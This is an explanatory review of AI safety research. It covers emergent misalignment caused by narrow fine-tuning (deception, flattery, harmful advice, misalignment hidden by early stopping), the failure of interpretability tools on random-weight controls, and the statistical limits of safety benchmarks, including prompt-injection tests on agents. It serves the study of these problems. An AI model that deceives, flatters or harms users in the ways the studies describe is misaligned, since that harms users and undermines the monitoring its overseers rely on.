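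The team did not establish why length had this effect. Long answers contain more tokens, so they may carry more weight in training. The model may also have learned to write long, careful answers and carried that style over to the test questions. The evidence comes from one model and mostly from one dataset. Still, a single uncontrolled difference between two datasets was enough to produce a false finding about how to cure misalignment. The team came across the problem while investigating why realignment depended so heavily on the dataset.

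The format of the training data also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training data in a different format without changing its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a programming exercise whose code contained the same advice, and turned insecure code into a conversation in which a user asks for help. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 percent on average. Advice generally caused more misalignment than the same material written as code, probably because advice looks more like the test questions.

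Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice misaligns models more than fine-tuning on insecure code does. But the three advice datasets also share a format, and format alone accounts for a large part of the difference, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that bad advice is a more harmful lesson than bad code.

### Where the judge draws the line

An answer with an alignment score below 30 counts as misaligned, but the concept of misalignment gives no reason to put the cutoff at 30. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the choice matters by scoring the same answers under different rules. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.87 percent when only scores below 30 counted, and 42.00 percent when a score of exactly 30 also counted. The judge had evidently given a score of exactly 30 to about 15 percent of the answers.

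A simple remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge model assigns to it before writing a score. The average rarely falls exactly on 30, and with this method the rate was 32.71 percent under either rule.

Changing the judge causes a bigger problem. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini and kept the same rule, the rate for one fine-tuned model rose from 3.72 to 8.02 percent. They also object to wording that many studies copied from the original judge prompt, including the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful", which may push the judge towards low scores.

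Small samples of answers also add noise. *Trait-space Monitoring* calculates its noise floor for 72 answers, where one misaligned answer changes the misalignment rate by 1.4 percentage points.

All of this makes it risky to compare rates across studies, but comparisons within a study hold up much better. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether an extra kind of training reduces emergent misalignment, using 75 matched pairs of measurements, and recalculated the results with cut-offs of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. Misalignment fell in more than 96 percent of the pairs at every cut-off, but the average reduction grew from 1.6 points at the lowest cut-off to 6.7 at the highest. The choice of cut-off therefore did not affect the finding that the training helped, but it changed the estimated size of the benefit by a factor of about four.

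Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, made a similar check on a related effect. They fine-tuned small models on harmless material in which a behavior is appropriate, such as advice to researchers to keep all their data. The models then recommended the same behavior where it is wrong, for example to an app that holds private information about its users. Misaligned answers to the privacy questions rose from at most 2.4 percent to between 11.9 and 31.2 percent. Moving the cut-off between 50 and 90 on their scale changed the rates, but all four models still showed an increase. Bakman and colleagues distinguish this effect from emergent misalignment because it stays close to the subject of the training data. On the eight original questions, their models gave misaligned answers at most 2 percent of the time.

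Moving the cut-off cannot reveal whether a judge scores answers wrongly. To check that, researchers have to compare the judge's scores with those of people or other judges. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.60 with their judge. Schreiber and Goldstein found the same correlation between two judge models. A correlation of 0.60 is high enough to detect large differences between groups of answers, but too low to trust a judge's score for any single answer.

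### Evidence that the effect is real

Critics of the measurements mostly accept that the phenomenon exists. Rao and colleagues, who call it a mirage in their title, reproduced the misalignment but dispute how robust it is. The two largest effects in Schreiber and Goldstein's study are also hard to explain by chance. With both seeds, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3 to 4 points lower out of 10 after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, and the gap appeared in every checkpoint after the eighth update.

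When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned on the same 240 sentences, including models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that insecure code had left unchanged. This result is somewhat less surprising because some of the sentences concern human safety, which is close to the subject of the training data. Domingues and colleagues avoided this overlap by removing test questions on the subject of each training set. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment in the controls stayed close to zero, so the bad answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself.

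Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that involved no fine-tuning, so it had no training length, learning rate or LoRA settings to inherit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of harmful advice into the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and asked it 64 other questions. In one version, the advice appeared as examples of how an assistant had answered users. In the other, the same text appeared as documents to consult. The documents produced misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time. The examples raised that rate by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 points for advice on extreme sports.

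Liu and colleagues repeated this with ten separate sets of advice in each field, and the examples did more harm than the documents every time. If the two versions were equivalent, ten results in the same direction would occur by chance about twice in 1,024 attempts. The gap remained after they removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. People who did not know which version had produced each answer also found the gap. For sports, they judged 26.3 percent of the answers to be misaligned after training on examples, and 1.3 percent after training on documents.

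The gap varied much more in size than in direction. Among the ten sets of financial advice, it ranged from 11 to 41 points, so a study with one set could have reported almost any number in between. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for finance, and several other models showed none. The experiment supports the claim that fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow subject can spoil a model's answers on other subjects, but it cannot establish how often this happens.

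### Which models are affected, and how badly

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. For insecure code, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o with an estimated 200 billion parameters. For medical advice, it was 0.90 across the 12 open models. The effect of insecure code was consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters. But few of the models are that large, and they acknowledge that one or two of these could account for the correlation.

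Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets each. Instead of one misalignment rate, they measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, on about 400 questions each. For every kind they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. Dividing by 1 − r makes an increase count for more if the rate was already high. A rise from 60 to 70 percent gives 0.25, while a rise from 1 to 11 percent gives 0.10.

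The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, had an average Δ of 0.565, while the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, had 0.306. This shows that other differences between models matter more than size below 200 billion parameters. It does not refute a threshold at that size, since none of the eight models reached it. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so part of its Δ may reflect general damage to the model rather than malice.

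At the other end was Qwen3.8-27B, with a Δ of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the recipe may not have reached much of this model, so the low Δ may not show that it is immune. Only 16 of its 64 layers use the standard mechanism for passing information between tokens, and the LoRA settings left the mechanism in the other layers untouched. The recipe was inherited and designed for a different type of network, and it may have had little effect here because it changed so little of the model. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed, so the smaller differences in the ranking may also be due to chance.

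The eight original questions did better in this comparison than their origin would suggest. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average Δ. But they missed some changes completely. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a rate of 0.00, although discrimination rose by a Δ of 0.18. Wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00, although deception rose by 0.31.

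Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one about unpopular tastes in art and music and the other made up of correct answers that mention excrement. The resulting models gave misaligned answers in 5.9 and 4.5 percent of their coherent responses, respectively. Kaczér and colleagues had reported 4.0 percent after training on misaligned code. A rate of 4 or 5 percent in a small model is therefore not evidence that harmful data had any effect that strange data would not. Gupta's team trained for three passes at ten times Domingues's learning rate, which may be why their harmless data produced more misalignment than Domingues's controls.

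### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. One popular account is that it strengthens a "bad persona" the model had already learned from human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that adding a particular pattern to a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning made it misaligned. Adding more of the pattern increased the misalignment, while the answers stayed fluent. So, at least in that model, the potential for misalignment existed before fine-tuning.

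Li and colleagues doubt that there is a single such pattern. Earlier work had found nearly the same pattern in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, but Li's team found that the pattern from insecure code barely resembled the one from medical advice, and that removing it from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. They propose that misalignment spreads to questions that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. This average uses the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, which inflates it, but they also found the relationship in many other layers.

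Fine-tuning on insecure code may also weaken a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the best-behaved models worsened most after this fine-tuning. However, good initial behavior did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (the correlation was −0.15), which suggests that well-behaved models lose more from any fine-tuning. Rao and colleagues looked for a sudden turn in the LoRA matrices that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw one around update 200 in one run, but it did not coincide with any change in the model's behavior.

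### Stopping early as a cure

Schreiber and Goldstein present early stopping as a practical remedy, and it is promising for insecure code. But their test for a safe copy is lenient. It accepts the latest copy that does not differ significantly from the control, and a real difference can miss significance by chance. Suppose a model is mildly misaligned at each of the three copies before the last, and the test detects this half the time. It will detect all three only one time in eight, so the search will accept a misaligned copy seven times out of eight.

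This is unlikely to explain the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, where every later copy failed the test. It is a more serious worry for the three models that became misaligned with only one seed, because their last safe copies came at updates 28, 32 and 36 out of 40. Scoring the chosen copies again on new sentences would settle the question.

Early stopping also failed on medical advice, where misalignment appeared on average after only 39 percent of the total drop in training loss, and no model reached 90 percent without becoming misaligned. Early stopping may also only hide the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein instructed the early-stopped models to be evil or malicious. Under the "evil" instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, closer to the 36 percent of its secure-code version than to the 74 percent of its fully trained version. Under the hostile instructions,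 Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the 52 to 53 percent of its fully trained version and about twice the rate of its secure-code version.

Other defenses may depend on training length in the same way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevents misalignment by penalizing changes to selected internal features during fine-tuning. This worked for one pass over the data, the usual length in these experiments, but misalignment returned when training continued. Companies that fine-tune models have no reason to stop after one pass if performance on their task is still improving. They also cannot copy a safe stopping point from the published runs, because that point ranged from update 8 to update 36, and for Qwen3-235B it moved from 24 to 12 when only the seed changed.

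## Interpretability methods tested against random models

The fine-tuning studies mostly judged models by their answers, and a short list of questions can miss a change that shows up elsewhere. Many safety researchers therefore also want to look inside the network. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behavior from its parameters and its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. In 2023 Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* explained that engineers know a network's arithmetic exactly but not why it produces the behavior they see, which makes it hard to diagnose failures or certify that a model is safe.

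Written reasoning has partly made up for this, because people could read how a model reached its answer. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that written reasoning may become less useful. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

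An interpretability tool has to give a different result when there is nothing to find. Researchers can check this with a negative control, such as a network with random weights. Several popular tools have done badly on such checks.

### Convincing pictures of nothing

A saliency map is a picture that highlights the pixels that most influenced a network's decision, such as the outline of a bird in a photograph that the network labelled "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The damaged network could no longer recognize birds, so a map that explained the recognition should have changed. The maps from some methods did change, but those from others, including Guided Backpropagation, barely changed.

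Those methods behave partly like edge detectors, picking out edges in the photograph regardless of what the network has learned. Anyone who saw only the trained network's maps would have found them sharp and sensible and attributed them to what the network had learned.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The team had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI interpretability has the same problem, and that several of its main methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical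 estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against an alternative explanation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the recent argument concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers had found that many neurons, the units of a layer that each output one number, responded to several unrelated things. This made it hard to say what any one neuron represented, and the SAE's inventors wanted to solve this problem.

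The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (concepts such as legal terminology) than it has neurons. It represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations, instead of giving it its own neuron. Spaces with many dimensions have room for a huge number of directions that hardly overlap. Cosine similarity, the standard measure of overlap, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Features therefore interfere very little if only a few are active at once.

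An SAE is a small extra network that tries to recover those features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The SAE processes each token in three steps:

1. It takes in x, the 2,304 activations at one point in the language model.
2. An encoder computes z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), where W_enc is a matrix, b_enc is a list of offsets, and f sets most of the results to zero. The list z has 73,728 entries, called latents, of which about 160 are active in a typical run.
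3. A decoder computes x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each latent has its own fixed direction, a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths. The result should be close to x.

Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of offsets to minimize the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty, the sum of the active latents' strengths multiplied by λ. Suppose x is (3, 1), the reconstruction is (2.9, 1.2), and two latents are active with strengths 2 and 1. The error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.03, so the loss is 0.08. Activating a third latent with strength 0.5 would add 0.005 to the penalty, so it would lower the loss only if it reduced the error by more than that. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest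 latents.

No term in this loss rewards a latent for matching a concept. Researchers hope that the lowest-loss way to rebuild the activations from a few parts is to find the parts the network uses.

### How language models grade the latents

Reading 73,728 latents by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models to describe and grade them. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE. For each one, they gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 passages that activated the latent most strongly and asked it for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o mini the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to predict which ones did. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

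In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mainly used a variant called fuzzing. They marked certain words in each passage, and a language model judged from the description whether those words had activated the latent.

Both scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active. A latent that responds only to the word "Tuesday" would score very well, even if the network never used it for anything.

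### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three kinds of random ones. For the first kind, they redrew every parameter at random, keeping the average and spread of each matrix. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. The third was the model before any training.

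They also needed a case in which even a random network should fail, so they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The model therefore received different noise each time the same token appeared.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random networks did worse in the smaller models. An Anthropic team had run this check on a one-layer model in 2023 and found that the scores did distinguish random from trained networks, which wrongly suggested that the check would also work on larger models.

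The noise control helps explain the result. A random network still receives the same numbers every time the word "Tuesday" appears, and its layers preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to detect. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In the trained networks, it spread more widely in later layers, as it would if those layers represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, most latents were active on only one or a few tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues suggest that text has the sparse structure SAEs are built to find, and that random networks preserve or even amplify it, but the paper does not establish the mechanism.

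So the SAEs were picking up something real in the text, not anything the network had learned. Suppose a safety auditor finds a latent in a trained model that is active on words such as "lie" and "lied", with the description "deception" and a high score. An SAE trained on a random network could contain a latent like that, so the latent is weak evidence that the model represents deceiving its users and no evidence that it deceives them.

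### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a different control. They left the language model as it was and made part of the SAE random, reasoning that a good score should depend on what the SAE has learned. They built three such baselines:

| Version | What stays random | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
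| Frozen decoder | The direction of every latent | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions can move, but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The mixture of activations that each latent responds to; the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The reconstruction score is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as positive reviews. The test picks the latent whose activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, then measures how accurately a simple classifier sorts examples using that latent alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents changes one fact without changing others. For example, the test transfers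 some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines scored about as well as the trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. They conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

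That conclusion is right, but the near-ties exaggerate it. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Taking the best of several baselines for each score also favors the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues compared the versions with three seeds each in three settings. The trained SAEs reconstructed significantly better in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

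The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its similarity limit leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with the direction of a real concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in this space typically reach only 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 caps the similarity a direction can learn at about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the baseline still did fairly well.

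The interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, so it is not surprising that their latents are easy to describe. The frozen encoder is the fairer test. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The score distinguished learned from random activity, but 30 percent is still high for latents that respond to random mixtures, and a researcher who showed only the best examples could make the frozen-encoder SAE look convincing.

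The editing scores need a different adjustment because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone, and such an edit fails the first completely and passes the second. Measured from 0.5, the trained SAE gained 0.22 and the frozen decoder only about 0.05. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. Even the trained SAEs were barely better than doing nothing in those settings, so the tie mainly shows that the editing test did not work.

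When an SAE's latents are probed for a concept, some will match it by luck, and a larger SAE has more of these false matches. If the match scores of 73,728 latents were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best would be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average.

### Scores that separate trained from untrained

A score can pass these checks if it measures something that random latents cannot reproduce. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., June 2026) introduced two such scores for image models. The first, MATCHScore, uses photographs in which people have labelled attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, a program finds the latents whose activity best matches the labels.

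The second, TAPAScore, measures whether those latents respond when the attribute changes. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In one set, the same bird has a solid belly in one picture and a striped belly in the other. In another set, a car or an umbrella disappears from a street scene. The score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in activity of the latents matched to the new attribute, and Δ_rem is the change for the attribute it replaced. If the "striped" latents switch on in 40 percent of pairs and the "solid" ones switch off in 30 percent, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

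TAPAScore fell almost to zero and MATCHScore dropped clearly for SAEs with random weights and for random activations. Three older scores were worse at distinguishing trained from untrained SAEs. One hardly changed between them, another separated them on only one of the two image collections, and a third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. An untrained SAE still gets some credit on MATCHScore, and more as the number of latents grows, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's score when they compare SAEs of different sizes. In some SAEs, adding latents improved the match with the labels but made TAPAScore worse, so a good match was partly coincidence.

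This shows that better scores are possible, but it does not settle the dispute about language models. The image models, CLIP and DINOv2, were trained in every comparison, so the study did not repeat Heap's test on random networks. Its untrained SAE is also easier to beat than Korznikov's partly trained baselines. Both scores require people to label the concepts first, which seriously limits their use in safety work, where researchers often hope to find something nobody thought to look for.

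### Is the tool at fault, or the scores?

Heap and colleagues first released their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later changed the title to place the fault with the metrics. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

Researchers should not use a score to choose between SAE designs if a random network or a partly random SAE can nearly match it, especially since the winning design often changes with the training seed. Flawed scores do not make SAEs useless, though. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

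A test on artificial data, where the true features are known, gives some evidence against SAEs themselves. Korznikov and colleagues made activations by combining 3,200 invented features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones. When every feature was equally common, three of the designs reproduced about two-thirds of the variation but found almost none of the features, and one of those three found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 percent, so the problem was solvable.

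The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation. TopK found 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, and nearly all of those were the most common ones. This is bad for safety research, because signs of deception or sabotage would probably be rare in ordinary text. The invented features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random versions of TopK performed close to the trained one.

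SAEs have also done poorly in some practical tests. Korznikov and colleagues cite a March 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described poor results on applied tasks and made SAE research a lower priority. They also cite a comparison in which simple methods beat SAEs at steering a model's behavior. The flawed scores made weak designs look good for too long, but better scores alone would not make SAEs work.

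### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The case for SAEs also assumes that single neurons are too tangled to study directly. Some early evidence for this came from a random control. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 study of image networks by Szegedy and colleagues found neurons no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the assumption and now rejects it. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found that a car feature in an image network seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs, and the field took this as an example of superposition. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that they misinterpreted it. If the network had stored the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from them, and none does. They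 published no other example of this kind, and he knows of none. As with Skinner's pigeons, the observation was sound, but people settled on one explanation too soon.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output. About 7 percent of poles have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

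Part of the result may come from what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He counts this as one job that grew, but a stricter reader might count two. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations a reader includes, and he calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether individual neurons are interpretable in a newer Qwen model. A language model that read a short description of a neuron could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. Heap's random networks did well on a similar measure, so this is weak evidence that the neurons play a meaningful role in the model. A better test was to switch off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations for each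 input, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. A random network could not produce this result because it already predicts text badly and has no performance to lose. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that do mix unrelated things.

A small share of the neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had one clear job, nobody could read that many for every token. This result doesn't test Cammarata's 90 percent, which is about what neurons do, not how many the model needs.

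In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

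This only partly answers the original objection, because neurons still respond to unrelated inputs. A researcher who sees the "John" neuron fire cannot tell which John the model is representing without looking at the rest of the network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide separate support for working with neurons. They traced how models produce particular outputs and found that neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from SAE features.

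SAEs might still be useful even if neurons are clean. Heap and Korznikov tested SAEs trained not on neurons but on the residual stream, the running total that shortcut connections carry from layer to layer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that networks pack extra features into the residual stream, where space is short, but not into neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, the evidence about neurons does not show whether the residual stream needs an SAE.

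*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares selected neurons in open models with trained tools on practical tasks that matter for safety research. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. These comparisons rely less on anyone's judgment of what a neuron means, because they measure results such as whether the auditor finds the hidden behavior. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques would work on the labs' unreleased designs.

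## What safety benchmark scores do and do not show

Interpretability tools cannot yet certify that a model is safe, so developers and regulators rely mainly on tests of what models do. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Safety researchers took the format from ordinary machine learning, along with its habits of reporting one score, comparing it with scores in other papers, and training models until the score improves. These habits work tolerably well for measuring how good a model is at something, but they can mislead badly when researchers want to know whether a model ever does something harmful.

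### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model has a chance p of failing each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n requests in a safety benchmark, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 requests the bound is 3/300, so a perfect result is compatible with a model that fails one time in 100.

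Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without deaths or complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff use it, as regulators require, to put an upper bound on the rate of a side effect that no trial participant had.

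Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that answers none of them harmfully could still have a failure rate of 0.57 percent, or one in 174. If users sent a million such requests, that rate would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. Kaur also calculated how often an unsafe model would pass a test without a single failure:

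| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Small tests can also make different models look the same. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on 50 cases from InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Ten resisted all 50 attacks. The confidence intervals for their failure rates reached 7 percent, so one of the ten might fail about 7 percent of the time and another almost never.

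The bound also assumes independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so each extra variation adds less information. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts are worth about 88 independent ones. The bound then rises from 1 percent to roughly 3.4 percent. Kaur cautions that putting the smaller number into the formula is only an approximation.

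Repeating the same prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic drew five answers to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts with at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, about half of the answers were more harmful. But the report does not give the number of harmful answers among all 1,640, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive one. Some failures are also too rare for this kind of sampling to find. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a harmful answer that appears once in a million tries, when a tester might draw ten answers per prompt.

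A count of zero also depends on how well the testers looked. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thorough the checks were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. In AI testing, an LLM judge often does the checking. If the judge notices only half of the harmful answers, zero reported failures in 300 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of 2 percent.

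Comparing the failure rates of two models takes even more data than bounding the failure rate of one. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Kaur calculated that a comparison on AdvBench would detect that improvement only 23 percent of the time, and that none of eight widely used test sets would reach 80 percent.

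### Test questions and real use

The 3/n bound applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in English and grants every one in Welsh. A test with 300 English prompts will find no failures, and adding more English prompts won't change that. If 20 percent of real dangerous requests are in Welsh, the model will grant that 20 percent. Kaur points out more generally that a perfect score sets no limit on failures in real use unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use.

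Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another well-known set, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real questions. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary conversation. They may still represent deliberate attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

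For AI agents, the test environment matters as well as the questions. Li and colleagues analyzed 40 agent safety benchmarks and found that 34 use simplified environments, while only five run agents in isolated systems with realistic tools or on live websites. On one of the realistic benchmarks, agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 percent of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even though the requests were harmless. On an older benchmark, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that simplified tests understate the danger, but this comparison is weak evidence because the benchmarks used different tasks and the lower figure is for the best agent only.

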